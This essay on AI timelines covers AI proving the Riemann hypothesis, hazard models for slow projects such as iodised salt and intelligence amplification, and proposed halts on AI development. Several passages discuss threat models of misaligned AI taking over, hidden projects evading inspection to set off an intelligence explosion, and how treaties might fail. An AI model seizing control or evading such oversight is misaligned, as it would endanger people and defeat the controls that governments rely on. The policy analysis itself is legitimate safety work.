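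If this is right, such systems should struggle with tasks that no human has shown how to do. Mathematics offers a good test, because an open problem has no solution for a model to copy. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd describes, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each) was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem.

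On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community verified it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

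These results refute a strong version of the copying argument, since the training data couldn't have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had one. Benson-Tilsen listed three features that make a task easy for language models, and this problem had only one of them, which was that a computer could score the answer. The problem wasn't short, and it wasn't well covered by examples of success.

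That remaining feature is the best defence of the missing-ideas view. A system that can test each step can try enormous numbers of combinations and keep the ones that work, and it may make a great deal of progress without forming a concept that mathematicians would call new. The explanation that came with the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, which looks more like exhaustive work than a fresh idea. People also did some of the conceptual work: Bernhard Riemann posed the question, Alpöge guided the approach, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. No comparable checker exists for a new theory of what intelligence is, or for a claim that a very capable AI will stay aligned.

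Each of these points has an answer. The length may reflect haste, because a version of 76,000 lines followed within five days of the original 17 million, and an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed it by computer. Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". On the human origin of the question, Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who argued within a week of the announcement that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Benson-Tilsen makes a more careful version of this argument in an essay, advising that when an AI does something impressive, people should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. That is sensible in any one case, but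 if people did it every time, no achievement could ever count as evidence of general intelligence.

Yudkowsky's reply does not depend on whether the AI formed a new concept. He argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Researchers can train a model with a changed design and measure whether it improves. If ideas are missing, AI might find them by trying many candidates, without first gaining the understanding of intelligence that Benson-Tilsen thinks necessary. Benson-Tilsen could answer that such tests reward small improvements to existing methods, and that a radically new idea may score badly until somebody has developed it for years. The results in mathematics cannot settle this disagreement, because a proof can be checked definitively, while a small experiment may mislead researchers about how an idea will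 work in a large system.

Still, a 3–10% chance of AGI by the mid-2030s is hard to defend after 2026. Benson-Tilsen's more recent position, that nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years, is easier to defend. Ord's distribution is well below that limit, at about 55% by 2041. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts may exceed it.

Hassabis has proposed testing more directly for new concepts by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to replace an accepted idea of space and time with a new one, whereas the Riemann proof required settling a question mathematicians had already stated exactly.

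## The value of a benefit that may arrive too late

A funder who accepts that AI may come first still has to decide how much to discount a project's value. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next one, so Ord guesses that a best option needing five to ten years would remain the best about half the time, even after this discount. A childhood intervention needs about 30 years, so it keeps a little under 30% of its value on the same forecast and much less on faster ones.

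### A constant annual hazard

The simplest assumption is that the annual hazard *h*, the chance that transformative AI arrives within the next year if it has not arrived yet, never changes. The chance of getting through one year without it is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through a maturation lag of *L* years is

P(*T* > *L*) = (1 − *h*)ᴸ

With a hazard of 5% a year and a lag of 25 years, for example, the chance of being in time is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The table compares lags of 1, 10 and 25 years. Its last column gives the average time researchers would have for their work before AI arrives, counting zero when AI arrives before the lag ends. This is roughly the chance of being in time divided by the hazard.

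| Annual hazard | Median wait for AI | In time after 1 year | After 10 years | After 25 years | Average working time after a 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 97% | 74% | 47% | 16 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 95% | 60% | 28% | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 90% | 35% | 7% | 9 months |
| 20% | 3 years | 80% | 11% | 0.4% | 1 week |

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still roughly agree on whether a one-year project will pay off in time, since raising the annual hazard from 3% to 10% cuts its chance of doing so from 97% to 90%. The same change cuts a 25-year project's chance from 47% to 7%. At a 3% hazard, the one-year project is about twice as likely to pay off in time as the 25-year one, and at 20% it is more than 200 times as likely.

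The last column matters because a benefit that arrives only a few months before transformative AI is worth little if the research takes years. A lag of 25 years is also fairly short for iodised salt. With a 30-year lag and a 5% annual hazard, the chance that the benefit arrives in time drops to 21%.

### A hazard that falls over time

Few forecasters believe the hazard is constant. Carl Shulman has argued that it is unusually high at present because developers have been increasing the computing power they use for AI four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history, so they are moving quickly through the range of amounts that might be enough. If the growth slows and transformative AI still has not arrived, the hazard should drop. TsviBT, who quotes the argument, accepts it only if every necessary input is growing that fast, and doubts that the supply of original thinkers is.

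Suppose the hazard is 15% a year for five years and 3% a year after that. The chance of being in time after 25 years is

0.85⁵ × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 24%

If the hazard stayed at 15%, the chance would be under 2%. The median wait is a little over four years in both cases, so a funder cannot tell from the median which case they are in.

A falling hazard also narrows the gap between slow and moderately slow projects. In the example, a ten-year project has a 38% chance of being in time, only 1.6 times that of the 25-year project. With a constant hazard of 15% a year, it would have 11 times the chance. Most of the loss comes in the first five years, so a project that can't finish by then loses fairly little more by taking longer. Projects that pay off within a year or two keep their large advantage.

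The hazard can fall even if nothing about AI development changes, because people learn which view was right. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a fast view, with a hazard of 20% a year, and a slow view, with a hazard of 2%. A benefit that takes 25 years has a 0.4% chance of being in time on the fast view and a 60% chance on the slow view, which average to about 30%. Averaging the hazards instead, to 11%, would wrongly give about 5%. If ten years pass without transformative AI, the fast view will have lost most of its credibility, and the funder's hazard for the following year will be about 4%. Anyone who is seriously unsure about AI timelines should therefore expect slow projects to have a better chance than if their present hazard stayed constant.

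### Benson-Tilsen's model of starting sooner

Multiplying a benefit by the chance that it arrives in time gives the value of a project that either happens or does not. Funders often have to decide instead whether to make a project happen sooner. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calculates the value of speeding up a plan that would prevent AGI from destroying the world.

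Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density for the plan taking *t* years once it has begun, and let *F*(*u*) be the probability that AGI has ruined the world by year *u*. The benefit of beginning in year *s*₁ instead of a later year *s*₂ is

∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

with *t* running from zero to infinity. If the plan takes *t* years, the early start finishes it in year *t* + *s*₁ and the late start in year *t* + *s*₂. Starting early makes a difference only if ruin would have come between those two dates, and the square brackets give the chance of that. The integral then averages over all the times the plan might take.

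Benson-Tilsen begins with an example he calls implausible, in which each of the next 100 years has a 1% chance of ruin. Each year saved then reduces the risk by one percentage point, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than a century.

Benson-Tilsen's more realistic example is about human intelligence amplification. For 20 years after somebody creates the method, the amplified people have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average. The stage lengths are random, and their total follows an Erlang distribution. On average, the solution comes 40 years after the method. For AGI ruin, he uses a constant hazard of 5% a year.

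A constant hazard lets the integral split into three numbers that anyone can check on a calculator. For starting in 5 years rather than 10, they are:

- 0.95⁵ − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.175, because the world is 17.5 percentage points more likely to reach year 5 than year 10;
- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.358, the chance of then getting through the 20 years without ruin;
- 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.0513)¹⁰ ≈ 0.377, the chance of finishing all ten stages before ruin, where 0.0513 is the 5% annual hazard expressed as a continuous rate.

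Their product is a little under 0.024, which Benson-Tilsen gives as 0.023, so starting five years sooner removes about 2.3 percentage points of existential risk. The reduction is 4.2 points for starting in 5 years rather than 15, 1.8 points for 10 rather than 15, and 3.2 points for 10 rather than 20. If the hazard is 3%, starting in 10 years rather than 15 removes 3.1 points.

The gain from starting earlier shrinks fast at higher hazards. Starting in 5 years rather than 10 is worth 0.4 percentage points at a hazard of 10% a year, and less than a hundredth of a point at 20%. The ten random stages have little effect on these results, which would be nearly the same if the plan always took exactly 40 years.

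Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* uses a simpler version, supposing that a plan would save the world in year 40 instead of year 50. At an annual hazard of 5%, the gain is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, which Benson-Tilsen calls extremely aggressive, the gain is still about 1 point, and he considers even a one-point reduction in existential risk very valuable. At 20%, though, the gain is about a hundredth of a point, so a funder who holds the fastest forecasts and expects them to fail only rarely can do the calculation and still dismiss the project.

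Methods for childhood intervention already exist and could be used now. However, 20 years is too short an estimate of the time before research begins, because the lag for iodised salt is about 28 years. Using 28 years instead cuts every result at a 5% annual hazard by a third. Starting now rather than in five years would then reduce risk by about 2 percentage points, if the children could do everything Benson-Tilsen expects of amplified people.

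### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen chose the assumptions to make the calculations easy and says they may not be realistic. TsviBT recommended the model again in March 2026 but warned that some of the assumptions are "rather questionable".

The model assumes that ruin is certain without the plan. If the world could avoid ruin in other ways, the result shrinks in proportion to the chance of ruin without the plan. For someone who thinks misaligned AI has a one-in-five chance of ruining the world, 2.4 points becomes about 0.5. Because the plan only helps with AI that arrives decades from now, the relevant risk is from that later AI, and it could well be lower.

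The model also assumes that the plan works once it is finished. It gives the amplified people a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years and treats their eventual success as certain. Benson-Tilsen calls this arguably optimistic but not crazy, and says the numbers should be reduced by the chance that such a group never succeeds. They should probably be reduced further for the chance that the people building AI do not use the solution.

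The most troublesome assumption is that the plan's finishing date and the date of AGI are independent. More capable people could bring AGI closer, as MIRI worried in 2013. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he could think of why amplification might increase the risk. One commenter on *FAQ* wrote that getting more people with high IQs to think about AGI had already been tried, and that it sped up AI. Another pointed out that if more people work on building AGI than on making it safe, a general rise in intelligence helps the builders more.

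Children can't speed up AI before they grow up, so this effect would begin only in the research stages. If it raised the hazard during those stages from 5% to 8%, the chance of getting through all ten would fall from 38% to 21%. Benson-Tilsen answers that alignment takes more brainpower to get started on than AI development does, so extra geniuses help alignment more. That may be right for geniuses, but it is a much weaker defence of a measure that raises a whole region's IQ by a few points, because most of the extra ability would go into the fields where able people already work, and far more of them build AI than align it.

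The two dates may also share a cause. If new ideas about minds are hard to find, both AGI and alignment will take a long time. If AI tools speed up research in general, both may come soon. In Benson-Tilsen's example, the plan takes 40 years on average and AGI arrives in less than 20, so the plan usually finishes first only when AGI is late and the research goes quickly. If the dates tend to move together, that combination becomes rarer and the model's results are too high. But progress on amplification might reduce the pressure to gamble on AGI, though Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be fairly small.

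### The share of the risk that a plan removes

The largest correction for childhood interventions has nothing to do with dates. Let *D* be the chance of ruin from late-arriving AI without the plan, and *r* the share of that risk which the plan removes if it finishes in time. Then

reduction in risk = (gain in the chance of being in time) × *D* × *r*

Benson-Tilsen's 2022 example sets both *D* and *r* to 1. His idea of amplification gives some reason for a high *r*. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* defines "strong" amplification as creating many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. About one person in a trillion is that far above the mean by chance, so probably no such person is alive. In the comments on *FAQ*, he describes a lower target of letting any parents who want it give a child an expected IQ of about 175, five standard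 deviations above the mean.

Childhood interventions have far smaller effects than this. Even iodised salt raised IQ by only about one standard deviation where deficiency was worst, and most other measures do less. Suppose *D* is 0.2, strong amplification would remove half of the remaining risk, and a childhood programme would remove a thousandth of it. These shares are illustrative, and the childhood programme's real share depends on how many extra researchers it produces. With the 2.4 points from the example above, strong amplification would reduce the risk by 0.24 points and the childhood programme by 0.0005.

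The delay is therefore not always the main objection. At a hazard of 5%, a 30-year lag divides the benefit by about 5, which matters much less than the 500-fold difference in what the two plans achieve. A funder who assumes that hazard and rejects iodised salt as a way to help alignment should do so mainly because its effect is small. At a hazard of 20%, the same lag divides the benefit by about 800, and the delay alone is enough reason to reject it.

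### Leverage at different dates

So far the benefit has been a fixed amount for any arrival date after the children start work. But an extra researcher might matter more in some years than in others. If *B*(*t*) is the improvement that a given effort makes when AI arrives in year *t*, then

expected benefit = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *B*(*t*)

where the sum runs over all arrival years. People who plan work on AI safety call *B*(*t*) leverage.

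The most detailed attempt to compare leverage across dates is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They consider three worlds, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and two ways of doing good. Work to prevent AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it saves. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

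Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. People who already know the field and can start at once have the most leverage near the early end of that range. Money has the most leverage near the later end, because organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend it well. Work on improving the future probably has the most leverage if transformative AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

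As part of their reasoning, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be in each world, given no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, ending up with enough people whose values are good enough, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Taylor's products were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The main problem in the early world is the risk that a few people take control during very fast progress, while in the late world it is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

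The two authors' estimates differ by a factor of about four, and the authors call some of their numbers "illegible guesses". They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the early world first. The numbers are too weak to support much of the argument. The qualitative reasons are better, and most of them are reasons not to rely on researchers who start in the 2050s. If AI arrives that late, governments and charities will have had decades to notice the danger, and progress at the end will probably be slower, which gives institutions time to react. So the risk is probably lower, and a larger field is working on it. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. Even at 10%, a field would be 14 times as large after 28 years, and one more researcher would make correspondingly less difference.

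Their other conclusion gives more support to childhood interventions. If leverage over the quality of the future is highest when transformative AI arrives late, a generation of healthier and abler adults might do more good as voters, officials and scientists than as alignment researchers. AI would then be a reason to fund the interventions, though not for the sake of alignment.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

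Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people in the field should concentrate on short timelines. A 2026 post by tlevin in the newsletter Multiplier summarizes his reasons as neglectedness and tractability. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them contributes more. Helping is also easier because the companies, technical methods and political leaders involved will probably be ones already visible today. Greenblatt adds that early arrival is riskier, and that work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI arrives early. He is most sympathetic to the counterargument that efforts to improve the future in other ways may have more leverage later.

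Greenblatt estimated in conversation that 15% of the important decisions about AI would come before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after 2036. The post weights the earliest period by 3, the middle two by 1 and the last by one third, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The share before 2029 rises to 44%, and the share after 2036 falls to 13%. A master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective looks worthwhile on the unweighted figures but not on the weighted ones, because the student spends the most valuable two years in class.

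Children born in 2028 could contribute to only part of that last 13%. However, the weights come from an internal survey on a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be "totally wrong". If the period after 2036 had a weight of 1, like the two periods before it, its share would be 31%.

It also makes sense to apply only part of the discount to childhood interventions. According to the post, a master's degree and research aimed at distant AI both lose value because more people will be working on the problem later, but the research loses more because it depends on guesses about what AI will be like by then. General ability is useful whatever the AI is like, so in this respect a healthier childhood is more like the degree than the research.

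Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* compares the reasons for acting on short AI timelines with the reasons for acting on longer ones. Short timelines are more neglected and easier to predict, and someone who expects AI to go well should think most of the remaining danger lies in it arriving unusually early. People who prepare for early arrival can also change plans if AI comes late, while the reverse may not be possible. In favour of longer timelines, many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, some projects have to be done in sequence, and a later government may be more willing to regulate AI. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may also expect AI to have come late in most of the scenarios where humanity survives. Delaney finds the balance hard to judge, but leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's own forecast. On Ord's forecast that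 is about seven years away, when children born in 2028 would be starting school.

Two of these points conflict directly, and that conflict causes much of the disagreement about slow projects. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. An optimist might put the chance of disaster at 20% with early arrival and 2% with late arrival. About nine-tenths of the danger then comes from early arrival, so it makes sense to work on that case. A pessimist might put the chances at 99% and 80%. Nearly all the hope of avoiding disaster then depends on late arrival, and effort spent on the early case may be wasted. TsviBT is even more pessimistic, writing in 2023 that if AGI came within five years everyone would die, because nobody would have solved alignment by then. Someone who holds that view has reason to work on things that help in 20 or 50 years, even if they think AGI is unlikely to take that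 long. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who thinks today's methods might be good enough.

Option value usually counts against slow projects, because a funder can wait to see whether AI is late before paying for them. Childhood interventions are an exception, because no amount of money in 2045 will produce a trained thirty-year-old from a child born in 2040. A funder who waits ten years for better evidence about AI also gets the researchers ten years later, and risks AI arriving between the two finishing dates. With a 5% hazard and an original finishing date 40 years away, that risk is 5 percentage points before any correction for *D* and *r*, the same figure Benson-Tilsen calculated for finishing in year 40 rather than year 50.

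### Slow projects in a joint portfolio

A project with low leverage and a poor chance of helping in time may still deserve some money if nobody else is paying for it. Benson-Tilsen argued this in 2023, and the argument does not depend on the prevailing view of AI timelines being wrong. Suppose everyone correctly believes that AGI will probably come within ten years. Each funder ranks the available projects and pays for the top few. Because the funders share the same belief, they choose much the same projects. A project that would help in 30 years but not in ten never ranks near the top, so it gets no money, although a single funder spending the whole sum would have given it some. People then stop proposing slow projects, and funders, who see no good ones, don't notice that anything is missing.

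The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the good done on each route grows with the logarithm of the money spent there, and the fast route has a weight of 95 and the slow route 5 after allowing for leverage and the chance of being in time. The value of the next dollar on a route is then its weight divided by the money already there, so the best split is 95% to 5%. If the slow route has only 1% of the money, its next dollar does about five times as much good as the fast route's. But the slow route's best share is no larger than its weight, and at a hazard of 20% that weight could be close to zero.

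Benson-Tilsen thinks human intelligence amplification is extremely neglected. *FAQ* asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on speeding up amplification. A commenter there doubted that AI timelines explain the neglect, since genetic enhancement also faces legal bans and social stigma. Benson-Tilsen replied that tens of people had given short timelines as a main reason for thinking the work would not help. The neglect may be easing a little. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) invites scientists with suitable projects to get in touch about funding.

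Ord makes a milder case for slow work. He would like governments and most other institutions to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that specialists in AI risk may already be planning too heavily around it, and that they undervalue work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, writing a book or finishing a PhD. All of these bring benefits far sooner than iodised salt does, and several can grow by attracting more people. Giving What We Can, for instance, had more than 10,000 members after 17 years.

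Neither argument supports childhood interventions as strongly as it supports the projects it was originally about. Governments and charities were paying for iodised salt and lead removal long before anyone worried about AI alignment. A donor who adds money for the sake of alignment joins a large existing effort, so the next dollar does less good than it would in a neglected field. There are exceptions, such as a region whose salt still has no iodine, but the donor would have to find them. Childhood interventions would also have to compete for the money set aside for slow projects with other uses, including reprogenetics, basic research and new institutions. In that competition, their long lag is less of a handicap than their small effect on each child.

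## Slowing AI development to give children time to grow up

When transformative AI arrives depends partly on whether people choose to slow its development. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody will. If governments did, children born in 2028 might grow up in time to work on alignment. But the most detailed plan for a slowdown would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, by only ten years, and those children will not reach the age of a typical new alignment researcher until 2055.

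### What a pause would be for

A pause makes AI safer only if something useful happens during it. If governments stopped development for twenty years and alignment research made no progress, people would gain twenty years of ordinary life and then face the same danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification as perhaps the main way out once the world has secured an unstable delay, chiefly because very intelligent people might solve alignment.

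Benson-Tilsen agrees, and thinks such people could also help the delay last. A richer and more capable society could put more effort into monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. AI researchers who now dismiss outsiders' warnings would find it harder to do so if the warnings came from many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than they were. However, these effects begin only when the amplified people grow up, so they cannot help sustain a pause during its first two decades.

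The formula for a constant annual hazard shows how a pause and a maturation lag trade off. Suppose AI cannot arrive during a pause of *p* years, and the hazard *h* then returns to its old level. If the pause is shorter than the lag *L*,

P(*T* > *L*) = (1 − *h*)ᴸ⁻ᵖ

On these assumptions, having a long-term solution a year sooner is worth exactly as much as extending a pause by a year. By the same formula, a pause can help the children even if it ends before they grow up. With a lag of 28 years, a ten-year pause raises the chance of being in time from 24% to 40% at an annual hazard of 5%, from 5% to 15% at 10%, and from 0.2% to 1.8% at 20%.

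The assumption that the hazard returns to its old level after a pause is weak. Companies may keep building data centres during the pause, then develop AI faster when it ends because they have far more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much. If a ten-year pause doubled the later hazard from 5% to 10% a year, the children's chance of being in time would be 15%, lower than the 24% they would have had without a pause.

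A donor can start a salt programme a year sooner without asking the American and Chinese governments, while pausing AI for an extra year requires their agreement. But a longer pause also helps every other slow project, including ordinary alignment research.

### Ten years of delay in *AI 2040*

The ten-year plan is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group recommends the plan but does not expect it to happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the scenario year by year. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and both countries halt new training runs while they inspect each other's data centres. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while they work on alignment. In 2040 they begin moving carefully towards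 superintelligence, which would otherwise have come in 2030.

A child born in early 2028 is 1 when the deal begins, 7 when AI matches the experts, and 12 when progress toward superintelligence resumes.

Plan A would use the extra time to have AIs work on alignment, not to make people cleverer. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that ten years of purely human research would probably not be enough to solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly do it in a few years. If they fail, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely. That is the case in which children born in 2028 could matter, since they would be 27 twenty years into a pause that began in 2035.

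*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another Plan A author, questions whether years of delay are the right measure of a slowdown. It argues that a slowdown should mainly aim to increase the effort that goes into safety and the "safety tax" developers can bear, meaning the extra resources needed to build an AI safely. Kokotajlo's example is an alignment method that works well but needs ten times the computing power. On this view, a short pause with a great deal of safety work could be better than a long one with little. A short pause would not help a childhood programme, however, because it would end before the children left school.

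Eli Lifland, another author, estimates that under Plan A about six years would pass between an Automated Coder and AI capable of taking over, compared with about one year in an all-out race, Hamamoto reports. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and 25% in the race, but is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Even if the figures are only roughly right, most of the improvement would come before any child born in 2028 had finished primary school.

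Individual authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto, or between 5% and 20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Plan S and a longer halt

The scenario also sketches Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier AI development altogether. Its authors sympathise with this plan but do not recommend it because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), they expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers Plan S. Soares expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks Plan A's best hope is that the evidence it produces will persuade world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

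Some supporters of a slowdown want a halt about as long as a childhood. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favoured trying to gain more than 25 years. The commenter also liked a variant of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms keep improving, and guessed that this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years.

Another commenter there asked why Plan S did not include human intelligence enhancement. The author who drafted that part of the scenario replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world might become better prepared. Public debate might also improve, or reliable lie detectors might become widely used. The author shared MIRI's old worry that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner, and admitted some reluctance to raise a subject that makes people angry unless it seemed important.

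The commenter replied that the authors preferred Plan A partly because they did not see what people would do differently with the extra time, and proposed using that time for enhancement. The commenter argued that humanity should wait until it can think better, just as people avoid making important, irreversible decisions when they are drunk or tired. Borrowing an analogy from Benson-Tilsen, the commenter added that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

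The commenter and the author then disagreed about how quickly enhancement could spread. The commenter had imagined raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations. The author thought this almost impossible in less than 30 years and very unlikely even in 60, because most people would accept the technology only after seeing how the first enhanced children turned out as adults.

Iodised salt doesn't face that obstacle, but its gains are far too small for the commenter's argument to carry over. Its advantage in a halt of 25 or 30 years is that it can start at once. A third commenter, kman, who co-wrote a post about editing adults' genes, thought that germline engineering (changing the genes that children inherit) was quite likely to work within the next couple of decades, and that a scenario as long as Plan S ought to mention it. If the method were ready in 2046, the first children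 born with it would turn 27 in about 2074, some 15 years after the end of a 30-year halt that began in 2029. Children born in 2028 would already have been working for a few years when that halt ended. Parents can use embryo selection today, so this comparison applies only to the more powerful genetic methods.

MIRI's treaty work would end the halt when a condition is met, not on a set date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers illustrative wording for a treaty to stop anyone from building it. A condition suits a slow project better than a deadline, because a halt that continues until somebody solves alignment could last until the people who might solve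 it have grown up. But the 2025 proposal acknowledges that a halt would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Governments would have to accept those losses for nearly three decades before the first children helped by a new programme reached 27.

### How long an agreement could last

Arms control treaties offer some precedent. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after thirty years. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt that began in 2029 would have to last 26 years, nearly as long as the START treaties did, for children born in 2028 to reach 27.

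The authors of *AI 2040* do not expect their own deal to be that durable. They estimate roughly a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the yearly risk stayed the same after that, the chance of its surviving intact for 26 years would be

0.52²·⁶ ≈ 18%

Friedman mainly objects that the scenario assumes the political change that would make such a deal possible. Multiplying the 18% by a one-in-ten chance of getting the deal leaves about 2%. This figure would apply to Plan S only if a shutdown were as likely and as durable as Plan A, and the authors expect it to be less stable. Still, 2% is about nine times the chance the children would have if there were no pause and the annual hazard were 20%. For a funder with very short timelines, a childhood programme's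 chance of success therefore depends almost entirely on a long halt.

Plan A would make the growth in computing power reversible, to limit the damage if the deal fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without starting a world war. Alexander thinks that a deal which achieves nothing for fifty years will probably collapse and leave everyone where they began, so the countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two. That may be sound advice for keeping a treaty alive, but following it would rule out waiting for children to grow up.

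One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that governments destroy the advanced chip factories, the machines inside them and the equipment for making those machines, so that an agreement to slow AI would keep delaying it even after the agreement collapsed. The commenter estimated that after a collapse, countries would need another 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again. An agreement that held from 2029 to 2040 could therefore delay AI until between 2050 and 2060. This proposal best fits the children's timetable. One Plan A author replied that it might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects.

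**Better algorithms.** Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which inspectors can count. Another commenter predicted that researchers free to talk and publish would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. That commenter wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries, as the United States has for some research on radar and nuclear weapons. An author answered that Plan A already tries hard to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. The author was still open to harsher rules if governments wanted them. Alexander concedes that stopping this progress entirely might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown. He writes that no inspection regime can work once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous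 AI. The yearly risk of failure would then rise as the agreement aged, and 18% would be too optimistic.

**Secret projects.** Alexander assumes that each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and reports the Plan A authors' calculation that a hidden project would need a little over ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. One of them says in a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. This is reassuring for a ten-year delay but much less so for a 26-year one. Kokotajlo adds that under Plan A the legal projects can speed up enough to stay ahead of a hidden one, while under a complete halt only the hidden project advances. The author who answered the chip-factory proposal imagined a secret team in 2040 whose algorithms had become ten to a hundred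 times more efficient and that was a few years from automating AI research.

The commenter who made the proposal was less worried, and argued that spies would probably find a secret project, that its chips would mostly wear out in about five years, and that even a very capable AI would have trouble taking over a world without advanced robots or large data centres. Someone else objected that each government would still gain by secretly building an AI a little stronger than the treaty allowed, no matter how dangerous both sides believed AI to be. The author did not think the answer was obvious. It probably depends on how long the halt has to last, because a secret team hiding for 26 years has more chances to be caught but also more time to succeed.

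### Policy in December 2026

No government has yet adopted anything close to a halt. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Those measures may catch some dangerous systems, but they do not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

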